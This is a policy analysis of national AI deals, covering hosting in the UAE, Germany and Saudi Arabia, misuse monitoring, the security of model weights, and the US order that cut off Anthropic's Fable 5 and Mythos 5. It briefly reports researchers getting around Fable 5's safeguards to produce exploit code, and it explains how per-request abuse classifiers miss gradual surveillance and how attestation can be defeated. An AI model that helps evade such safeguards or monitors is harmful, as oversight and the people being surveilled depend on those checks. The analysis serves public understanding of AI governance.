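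By then the site had become a military target. In March, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of its supposed location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

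Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was quietly revising the plan for the whole campus. Four said it would probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of a single 10-square-mile site. The first phase would go ahead with extra protection against air attack. Officials were considering underground buildings, missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete. Two sources said facilities for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains.

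The sources were anonymous, but they included an American official and industry executives who had been briefed on the talks. G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that the details were under continuous review, which doesn't contradict the sources. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan.

Dispersing the campus would make it harder to destroy but also harder to supervise, because OpenAI and Oracle would need trusted staff and physical security at many sites. At the mountain facilities, the problem would be access, because armed forces rarely let foreign technicians move freely around their secure sites. If the UAE ran those facilities itself, its military computing would move from an American-run service to a sovereign cloud, or to models whose weights the UAE holds. No report identifies which models would run there. OpenAI's policy requires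 the company's approval for national security work.

The attacks also show a drawback of strict data residency. OpenAI stores backups of a ChatGPT customer's content in the same region as the original, so every copy of an Emirati ministry's content may be within range of the same missiles. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Estonia, by contrast, keeps backups of its most important state records in Luxembourg, under an agreement that gives the site protections like an embassy's.

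### Local operators in Germany and Saudi Arabia

Germany chose a local operator. OpenAI (2025) announced OpenAI for Germany that September with the German software company SAP. The service, which the partners aimed to launch in 2026, would give public employees access to OpenAI's models through Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that uses Microsoft's Azure technology. SAP planned to expand Delos Cloud to 4,000 AI chips, half the number that Stargate UK was supposed to start with. That is enough to run models for many officials but would contribute little to training a frontier model.

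OpenAI did not say in the announcement who would watch for misuse. On the ordinary Azure service, Microsoft stores prompts for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and OpenAI cannot see them, according to an answer on the support forum Microsoft Q&A (2025). A forum answer from early 2025 is weak evidence about a German government cloud in late 2026. But if Delos works in a similar way, an SAP subsidiary would do the monitoring, and OpenAI might learn very little about how German ministries use its models. This matters less in Germany than it would in the Gulf, because German courts, journalists and data-protection authorities can also find out what a ministry is doing.

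xAI's arrangement with Humain could turn out to be either American-run or local. Besides deploying Grok across Saudi Arabia, the companies planned a data centre of about 500 megawatts, but the public does not know who will run Grok for Saudi ministries. If SpaceXSI, as xAI is now called, runs it, the arrangement will resemble Stargate UAE. If Humain does, it will resemble Delos with a state-backed company in SAP's place, and the Saudi state would in effect be monitoring itself.

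Even if SpaceXSI ran the model, it might not see much, because its standard business terms require zero data retention for personal data.

### Why privacy makes misuse harder to see

To catch misuse, OpenAI by default stores prompts and answers from its developer service for up to 30 days, along with the labels that automated classifiers attach to them. Approved customers can opt out in two ways. Modified Abuse Monitoring leaves their content out of these logs. Zero Data Retention does the same and also stops some features from saving content. Under either option, the customer becomes responsible for making sure its users follow the rules.

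A government that builds on this service and wants its data stored at home has to accept one of these options or a close substitute, because OpenAI requires approval for reduced monitoring before a customer can choose any region outside the United States. The requirement makes sense, since local storage would mean little if a month of prompts were kept in an American log. But storing data at home therefore usually reduces what OpenAI's staff can see. Storing data in the UAE requires an additional approval, for which OpenAI gives no criteria.

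Automated checks still run on each exchange under zero retention. They work well for a request that is dangerous by itself, such as one for nerve-agent instructions, but badly for harm that builds up gradually. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect, questions that together suggest a cyberattack.

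Surveillance can look even more innocent. On Monday an interior ministry might ask a model to translate a journalist's posts, on Tuesday to list the people who replied, and on Wednesday to compare their writing with anonymous leaflets. A reviewer with a month of logs could recognise an investigation of the journalist's contacts, but a classifier that checks each request separately would label each one as language work.

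OpenAI's proposed answer is Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) and now lists among its options for developers. The customer's content stays on machines the customer controls, or on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges and send OpenAI only the type and severity of what they find. OpenAI's staff see the text only if the customer decides to share it.

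This should work reasonably well against a rogue employee or an outsider with a stolen password, because the customer also wants to catch them. It is much weaker if the customer itself is misusing the model. A ministry might tamper with the stored records, and it would have no reason to hand over text that incriminated it. OpenAI would then have to decide how to respond to a major customer's misuse from a label alone. DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* identifies cyberattacks as the main threat behind the system and notes that OpenAI has not disclosed its criteria for calling something unsafe. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the system looks for political surveillance.

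OpenAI can withdraw its promise of zero retention for particular models and customers if it needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It can then keep and read the content that its classifiers flag. But it says it will notify the customer in writing first, which would give a ministry with something to hide time to move the work to another model.

Anthropic initially made the opposite choice. From 9 June 2026, it kept prompts to its most capable models and their answers for 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The rule applied on every platform, so customers could not avoid it by using Microsoft's or Google's cloud. The company called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests" and predicted that customers would dislike it.

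Many businesses declined to use the new model, and Anthropic backed down on its data retention rule within three months. Nicole Willing reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) that the company plans to replace the rule with a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers will still have to keep 30 days of records, but on their own servers or a cloud provider's, where automated systems will scan them. This is close to OpenAI's design and has the same weakness against a dishonest government.

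Suppliers have a commercial incentive to give customers the privacy they want, and most customers who want it have good reasons. For example, a foreign ministry that knows about the US Cloud Act has good reason to ensure that an American supplier holds nothing an American court could demand.

### Protecting the weights from a host government

A supplier that hosts its model abroad also risks having the weights stolen. OpenAI does not publish the size of its models, but a model with a trillion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

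In its security paper for OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI promises "explicit and continuous oversight" of everyone who has access to its models, and a zero-trust architecture, in which every person and machine must prove it is authorized to use each resource, even inside the company's network. Other measures address insiders, suppliers, hackers and physical security. These are sensible protections against spies and thieves, but the paper does not discuss a host government that uses its own laws or police.

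Such a government might start by pressuring local staff. Emirati investigators could order a technician in Abu Dhabi to hand over a model and threaten prison for refusing. OpenAI's rule that nobody gets access without its approval would protect the weights only if the technician had no access to give. The best defence is to keep the decryption keys abroad and require several people in different countries to approve any export of the weights. OpenAI has not said whether it does this in the UAE. Local staff would still face threats, even if they could not comply.

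The government could also send officers into the building. At Stargate UAE they might not need to force their way in, because G42 is funding the site and the national security adviser chairs G42. If they unplugged and removed the servers, they would get encrypted disks and many valuable chips, which could still run an open-weight model. They would have a better chance of getting the weights if they left the servers running and attached their own equipment, because a running server has to hold the weights in a form it can use.

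A treaty could make such a raid illegal, but the host government could still carry it out if it were willing to accept the consequences. EnterpriseAM reported in 2025 that Washington had discussed "data embassies", cloud zones exempt from local data law, with Abu Dhabi and Riyadh. There is no public confirmation that Stargate UAE has this status.

Those consequences are probably the main protection. If the UAE stole a model, it would risk its supply of American chips and its investments in American AI companies to gain a model that would be out of date within a year. This is a strong deterrent in ordinary times, but it would be weaker in a crisis in which the UAE expected to lose American technology anyway.

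### What confidential computing can protect

Confidential computing comes closest of any technology to letting a supplier run a model in a building it doesn't trust. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area that the server's administrators can't read. Before sending anything secret, the supplier checks what software the machine is running through a step called remote attestation, in which the processor measures the software and signs the result with a key built into the hardware. If the measurement matches the approved version, the supplier releases the key that decrypts the model's weights.

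With this in place, an administrator at a local cloud company could restart a server but not copy the model from it. The technology can also protect the customer from the supplier. Rather than rely on a promise of privacy, a ministry could check that a machine runs software that scans prompts for abuse without saving them, and then send its prompts only to that machine.

The protection is much weaker against someone with physical access to the hardware. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and recovered secret keys that Intel processors use for attestation. With such a key, an attacker can make a compromised machine pass as a secure one. A state that controls the building has more money than a university laboratory and can take its time.

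Attestation also proves only which software is running, so someone still has to establish that the software is safe. Every update changes the measurement, and the customer must then inspect the new version or trust the supplier. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work in this area, lists software updates among the unsolved problems, along with incidents, appeals and whom each party has to trust. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that in both companies' new systems, the company's software has to decrypt and read a prompt to scan it, even if no employee ever does.

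Encryption also does not affect what an authorised user does with an answer. If an Emirati security agency has a valid account, confidential computing will protect its prompts about a dissident just as it protects a hospital's prompts about a patient.

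## How a breach is found and who can cut off the service

If a ministry misuses a model, somebody has to notice, work out what happened, decide whether to warn the ministry, and perhaps switch the service off. The party that knows most about the misuse is rarely the one with the most power to stop it. A local firm running the model may see every prompt but belong to the same state as the ministry. The US government can end foreign access to a hosted model in an evening, but it may not know what a particular ministry does with it.

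### From suspicion to suspension

Much of this comparison is inference, because the national agreements that would set out the procedure are secret.

| Party | What it can know | What it can do | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Prompts or safety labels, if it keeps them; usage totals | Warn, block requests, suspend the account | Privacy promises; the loss of a customer |
| Cloud operator | Storage and computing used; its own staff's emails | Disable particular services | The same, plus local staff's loyalties |
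| Local firm running the model | Potentially everything officials type | Block users or stop the service | It may belong to the state |
| US government | Company records, intelligence, tips from other firms | Order the supplier to stop; refuse more chips | Its published conditions barely mention domestic abuse |
| Recipient's courts and auditors | What they can make the ministry disclose | Order the ministry to stop | Their independence varies |
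| Journalists and campaigners | Leaks and victims' accounts | Publish | They can't switch anything off |

Suppose an interior ministry uses a hosted model to compile files on journalists. Automated checks may find nothing wrong with any single request. Billing records will show the ministry's usage climbing, but a tax office's usage would climb the same way if it were clearing a backlog. The first clear clue will probably come from a person, such as an official who leaks or a journalist who sees a file.

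The supplier then has to investigate. It can read the prompts if it kept them and the contract allows it to. Otherwise it has to ask the ministry. American investigators can demand whatever records a company kept. In a country with independent courts, the journalist could sue and a judge could order the ministry to produce its files. An auditor with the powers of Chile's comptroller might get the files sooner. An Emirati journalist could expect much less from suing a security agency.

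A warning works well if the minister didn't know what a junior official was doing, but it gives a minister who did know time to move the files elsewhere.

Suspension is technically simple, because the supplier only has to stop accepting the customer's credentials. Deciding how much to suspend is harder. If schools and hospitals share a national contract with the interior ministry, suspending the whole government over the ministry's breach cuts them off too, though they did nothing wrong. To suspend only the agency at fault, the supplier needs separate accounts for separate agencies, and it isn't public whether any national deal requires them.

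There appears to be no public case of a supplier suspending, or even formally warning, a partner government in a national AI deal. Most of these deals are under two years old, so there may not have been any breaches yet. Suppliers may also have settled problems privately, or not looked for them.

They could publish numbers without naming anyone. After Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance, affected technology companies published counts of the intelligence requests they received (Kerry, 2026, *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*). A yearly count of government customers warned or suspended would at least let outsiders see whether enforcement happens.

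### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft has cut off part of its service to Israel's defence ministry, though under an ordinary commercial contract and not a national AI deal.

In May 2025, after media reports and complaints from its own employees, Microsoft (2025) announced that its first inquiry, conducted internally and by an outside firm, had found no evidence that the ministry had broken the company's terms. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. Microsoft conceded that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did in a government cloud that other companies supplied.

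On 6 August, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Sources said the archive contained up to 8,000 terabytes of data and was held in a Dutch data centre, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. An archive of that size could hold roughly 280 million hours of calls at standard telephone quality.

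Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, with help from technical consultants. They reviewed Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open the archive. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to staff from the company's president, Brad Smith, explains that Microsoft does not read customers' content in this type of investigation. The records supported parts of the newspaper's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

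Some of the evidence was therefore in Microsoft's own records, but nobody seems to have told the company what the storage was for. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. The case is an awkward precedent for relying on suppliers to watch governments, because the first review missed even a customer storing a very large archive, and journalists had to supply the explanation.

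On 25 September Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted a campaign spokesperson who complained that Microsoft had disabled "a small subset of services to only one unit" and left most of the contract intact.

According to the Irish Examiner, Unit 8200 seems to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to requests for comment. The suspension stopped the unit from using those Azure services, but it came seven weeks after the report, so it probably didn't deprive the unit of the recordings. If another supplier will take the work, a suspension does little more than force a government to move it.

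Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 with its findings unchanged. The company's new controls include stricter reviews before national security contracts, repeat reviews when political conditions change, and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*).

Another control is closer oversight of staff who hold security clearances from foreign governments. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* reports that Microsoft's internal investigation had examined whether employees in Tel Aviv felt torn between the company and the military. It also reports that several of those managing projects with Unit 8200 had served in the unit or were still reservists. The Decoder (2026) reported that the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, left after the investigation.

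The same difficulty could arise with any security ministry. It will want cleared local staff on its account, and their clearances may bar them from telling head office what the work is for.

Even so, Microsoft acted against the military of a close American ally, which is more than any other supplier is publicly known to have done to a foreign government. It did so under pressure from employees and investors. A shareholder proposal for a report on human-rights due diligence failed but won 26% of the vote, according to results Microsoft published. Lawfare calls such companies "surveillance intermediaries" and points out that they now have "kill switches", as governments do.

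### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government cut off customers of Anthropic, an American company. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, particularly against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

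At 5:21pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties if it did not.

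Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in finding that, but according to Spencer Fane, more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

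In his letter, Lutnick gave a broader reason, warning of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models (Reuters, in iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

Access returned in stages:

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | Small group of Glasswing partners |
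| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 US organisations |
| 1 July | General public, worldwide | US organisations; access for foreign partners still under discussion |

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the shutdown. Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, sought an exemption for British citizens and companies. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. An administration official told the New York Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical" because the order was meant to protect American technology (reported in Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access*, 2026).

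Both quotations come from unnamed sources and make the talks in Evian sound more one-sided than they were. Diplomats told Reuters that several delegations had discussed a scheme for "trusted partners" with Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner. The partners could have been countries or companies, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). No allied country received an exemption afterwards.

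On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to the first trusted partners, more than 100 US institutions that included major companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees. An Indian engineer at an approved American bank could therefore use the model, while a British power company could not, even though the original order had been about nationality.

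On the same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, without needing a published order.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but refused harmless coding requests more often.

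The clearance is conditional. Lutnick wrote that "Commerce reserves the right to reevaluate the decisions made in this letter" if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal.

Allies did not immediately get everything they had asked for when the controls ended. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over Mythos 5 for its international partners, although before the order it had given selected organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the European Commission was still negotiating for access on 1 July and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

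### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security reports that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Anthropic letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

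Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal powers the letter relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

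The second power fits the order badly because the order also covered citizens of Britain and Japan, which are not countries of concern. Mayer Brown accepts that the fear of foreign military intelligence had some factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

It is also unclear whether anything was exported. A Fable 5 user sends a question to Anthropic's machines and gets text back, but does not receive the weights or the source code. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner access inside the United States counts as an export only if it "releases" technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS, Commerce's export bureau, explained in 2016 that potential access alone does not count.

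Commerce's best reply is probably that a model can be distilled, meaning that someone can ask it a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the rules exclude compiled software from this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make compiled software a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

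BIS's own November rule makes the theory look even weaker. If renting chips to a foreigner over the internet isn't an export, asking a model a question probably isn't one either.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick on 18 June whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act requires before it controls an emerging technology. They also asked who decides whether to restore access and by what criteria (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Legion LegalTech, a legal software company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never have to decide the question.

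The weak legal case for the order is little reassurance to a partner government, because Anthropic publicly disputed the order and still obeyed it the same evening. Any supplier facing prison terms and large fines would probably also obey first and contest the order later.

### What the order means for national deals

Washington's authority over the supplier was enough to cut off a foreign government's officials, without any authority over that government. An order worded like the June one would probably also cover the inference service that OpenAI runs in the UAE. The June order applied to transfers within a foreign country and to foreign nationals anywhere, so moving the machines to Abu Dhabi would not exempt the users.

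Using an older model would have helped more. The order named two new models but not the older ones, and the UAE's local service offers only older OpenAI models. That gives it some protection in practice, but no rule limits such orders to the newest models.

National deals might also make it easier to cut off one country without affecting others. The June order hit hundreds of millions of people, many of them Americans, which gave the administration a reason to settle quickly. A national deployment has its own accounts, and often its own region in the supplier's network, so OpenAI could switch off the Abu Dhabi service without disrupting customers in the United States. The separation that makes a service sovereign therefore also removes some of the domestic pressure to keep it running.

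There is no public evidence that the administration asked any ally for a concession in return for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. But a government can have leverage without making a demand. If Commerce decides who is a trusted partner, and can reverse that decision without a hearing, a foreign minister has reason to avoid quarrels with Washington over other issues. Andrea Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that the order was "inaugurating an era" in which the United States uses its AI as a weapon against traditional allies. A single episode that ended in 18 days is too little to establish an era, though it does show that the United States can use its AI effectively in this way.

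### How partner governments responded

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation", but that Canada and others would be at fault if they did not "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the admission that frontier models can be dangerous, but called the order "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI, according to Newsday (2026).

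Other politicians proposed sharing the cost. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The European Commission had already published a plan on 3 June that aimed for €422 billion of investment in chips, data centres, cloud computing and AI over ten years. The Commission has not settled where the money will come from, and the plan would require only about a tenth of cloud contracts to meet a strong European sovereignty standard.

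The UAE, which hopes to be on the list of trusted partners, did not object to the controls in principle but asked for a say in them. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that "trusted partners and strategic partners" should take part in the process so that they all apply similar standards.

Governments' next actions were much less dramatic than their statements. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on AI supply chains, while the restrictions were still in force. Abu Dhabi signed its five-year agreement with OpenAI in November, and Chile signed its memorandum two weeks later.

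Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when the Snowden story broke, expects the damage to last longer than that suggests. Distrust grew slowly then, through European court rulings and rules on where data could go, and it persisted after the American reforms. The comparison seems right about the timescale. A government cannot replace a frontier model in a summer, so if it keeps buying, that mainly shows it has no alternative.

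### Gulf money and the will to enforce

A supplier that can suspend a government's service may still decide not to. In the Gulf, the customer and the investor are often parts of the same state. MGX, the Emirati investment company, owns OpenAI shares, and regional funds were reportedly discussing a further round of $20 billion to $30 billion when OpenAI signed its Abu Dhabi agreements (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

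Other suppliers are in the same position as OpenAI. Qatar's sovereign fund joined Anthropic's funding round in September 2025, and both that fund and MGX joined xAI's in December 2024. Microsoft, by contrast, invested $1.5 billion in G42, but the effect is similar because cutting G42 off would damage that investment.

No public evidence shows that a Gulf investor has asked a supplier to overlook a breach, but a supplier might do so without being asked. Suppose OpenAI learned in the middle of a funding round that an Emirati security agency was misusing its models. Cutting off the agency could jeopardize Emirati investment in the round, contracts with the state oil company and the sovereign investor, and a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is paying for. The evidence would probably be ambiguous, and nobody outside the company would know about it. An executive could sincerely conclude that the company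 should investigate further before acting.

The usual reply is that suppliers have even more to lose by ignoring a breach, since they could lose their chip licences and their reputation. The licence argument is convincing for one kind of breach. If a Gulf partner passed computing power to a Chinese military company, the supplier would face prosecution and the partner would get no more chips. But the published licence conditions do not cover a government's surveillance of its own people, so the threat of losing licences does little to deter a supplier from tolerating such surveillance.

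Reputation matters more in such cases. Microsoft gave up some business with the Israeli military, and Anthropic lost its Pentagon work over terms it would not accept. Anthropic clearly thought its restrictions were worth angering a very large customer. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and barred defence contractors from using its models for government work.

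Both disputes became public, though. Microsoft's first review cleared the Israeli ministry, and the company changed course only after The Guardian published the details. The reporters had sources in Israeli intelligence, and Microsoft employees were protesting. Similar reporting is much less likely in the UAE, where the press is restricted. A supplier's fear of embarrassment therefore offers the least protection in countries where abuse is hardest to expose.

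Suppliers could make enforcement depend less on their willingness to act during a funding round, for instance by giving the decision to a committee that does not handle sales or fundraising, or by agreeing in the contract on what triggers a suspension. No published national agreement contains such a trigger.

### Why handing over the weights ends the power to cut off

All these cut-offs depended on the supplier running the service. Tech Policy Press observes that with hosted models, the technology "remains centralized while the capability becomes globally available". Every answer comes from a machine that the supplier controls, so once the supplier rejects the customer's credentials, the customer gets no more answers.

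A customer that has a model's weights can run it without credentials. If Humain had downloaded an open-weight model before an order like the June one, the model would have kept working afterward. The order might not even have applied to it, since the export rules exempt software that its maker has already made widely available.

The supplier and the US government could still withhold the next model, technical support and new chips. Over a few years that would hurt a government that wanted frontier performance, but it would do little to stop one that was translating and sorting intercepted messages, because last year's model can do that well and the chips already installed would keep running.

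This leaves suppliers with a conflict that the June order made worse. A democratic government that saw Fable 5 disappear overnight has good reason to ask for model weights. But a supplier that hands them over will lack its strongest sanction if that government, or a later one, uses the model against its citizens.

As a compromise, the supplier could deliver the weights in encrypted form and issue keys that expire after, say, 90 days. The customer could then keep using the model for up to three months after a sudden American order to stop service, and the supplier could still end the service by refusing to renew the keys. This would work only while the hardware kept the customer from extracting the decrypted weights, which is uncertain when a state controls the building. No supplier has said publicly that a national deal works this way.

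## Which governments are chosen and where the capability goes next

Nobody has published a single test for which governments may buy American AI. Some governments get chips or model access while others wait or go without. This can happen because American officials promote a sale, the country's rulers make a deal with Washington, or a supplier such as OpenAI wants the government as a customer. The UAE has benefited from all three.

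### The American SI Exports Program

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. It is now called the American SI (super intelligence) Exports Program. A State Department cable extended the new wording to emails, speeches, websites and job titles, but not to legal language, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*.

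The programme selects the companies that sell AI packages rather than the governments that buy them. Groups of companies apply to the Commerce Department with a "full-stack" package that must cover hardware, data preparation, models, security and applications. Commerce received 78 applications and in November picked 33 groups, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026).

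Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that American commercial diplomats will offer these packages to foreign governments from a "menu". A chosen group can get introductions to foreign officials, faster review of its export licence applications and referrals to federal lenders, but it is not guaranteed a licence or a loan. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal, offering only the layers it needs.

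The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires an American company to lead each selling consortium. American owners must normally hold at least 51% of the company behind the model, and Commerce also looks for hardware with at least 51% American content by value. No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China and Russia.

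The call for proposals contains almost nothing comparable about buyers. Commerce approves a package if it judges that approval serves the American national interest. It weighs the executive order's goals, cybersecurity, and national security, including who will use the technology and for what. None of the criteria concerns human rights or democratic oversight. An official could object to a secret police force as an end user, but would have to present the objection as a matter of American security.

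Applicants have a stronger case if the buyer is choosing between American technology and a rival from a country of concern, and if American diplomacy could influence the choice. This is a sensible way to allocate diplomats' time, but it also rewards governments for talking to Huawei, the Chinese chip and telecoms company, because the Commerce Department has less reason to act quickly for a country that would never buy Chinese equipment.

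Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If it mostly approves such deals, official backing will affect who gets credit for a sale more than who gets the technology.

### Pax Silica

The State Department runs a separate alliance, Pax Silica, on the supply chains behind AI. Seven countries, including the United States, signed its declaration in December 2025, and the total had reached 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Qatar and the UAE were the eighth and ninth to join, according to the Hudson Institute (2026).

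Pax Silica members seem to qualify by having something the others need. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* cites Japan and South Korea for chip manufacturing, Australia for minerals, and the UAE and Qatar for energy and "abundant sovereign capital". At least three members have committed money from their sovereign wealth funds. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state in charge, told IANS for *AI security* (2026) that the coalition would expand "in a way that we think makes sense for the group", which gives governments that want to join little guidance on how to qualify.

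The benefits are also vague. In the declaration, reprinted in full in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, the signatories "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The Atlantic Council adds that members will get "concierge" help with buying American AI products. Ten members, including Qatar and the UAE, signed a further declaration in November 2026 that proposes five working groups, including one on adopting advanced AI. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found that this second declaration doesn't specify how the ten members will carry out their commitments.

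Membership doesn't guarantee access to a model. Britain was a founding signatory but got no exemption when the US government cut off foreign users from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026.

The December declaration never defines a trusted partner. It comes closest in a passage on networks and data centres, which the signatories want to keep free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". Trust in this sense depends on whose equipment a country uses and whom it allows to access American technology. The text does not mention human rights or democracy.

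American policy was worded differently under the Biden administration, which offered in the State Department's *US International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024) to work with any country committed to technology that "fosters resilient and democratic societies". Microsoft announced its investment in G42 a few weeks before the strategy came out, and Washington still approved advanced chips for a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE later that year.

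### Chips in return for investment

The biggest chip allocations have come from bargains between governments. The U.S. Department of Commerce presents its chip deal with Qatar as a follow-up to an economic partnership worth "at least $1.2 trillion" that President Trump agreed with the country in May 2025. That sum is more than five times Qatar's annual economic output, so it presumably covers many years of trade and investment. The American rule that exempted Emirati buyers from chip licences also cites a trillion-dollar investment promise.

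The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had recommended something similar in an article published as the administration was abandoning the AI diffusion rule. It favoured using chips to make "smart deals with geopolitical swing states", meaning countries that could lean towards either Washington or Beijing. Whether a deal is smart depends on what Washington asks for in return. Publicly, it has asked for money, protection against diversion and distance from Chinese suppliers. The Gulf states badly wanted the chips, so Washington could also have asked for independent audits of how their security agencies use them, but there is no public sign that it did.

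A supplier can still refuse a government that the US government has approved. OpenAI's national security principles allow it to weigh a partner's human rights record and oversight, so on paper it applies a stricter test than either American programme. But OpenAI does not appear to have publicly turned down a national partnership on those grounds, though a refusal would probably stay private.

### How free the recipients are

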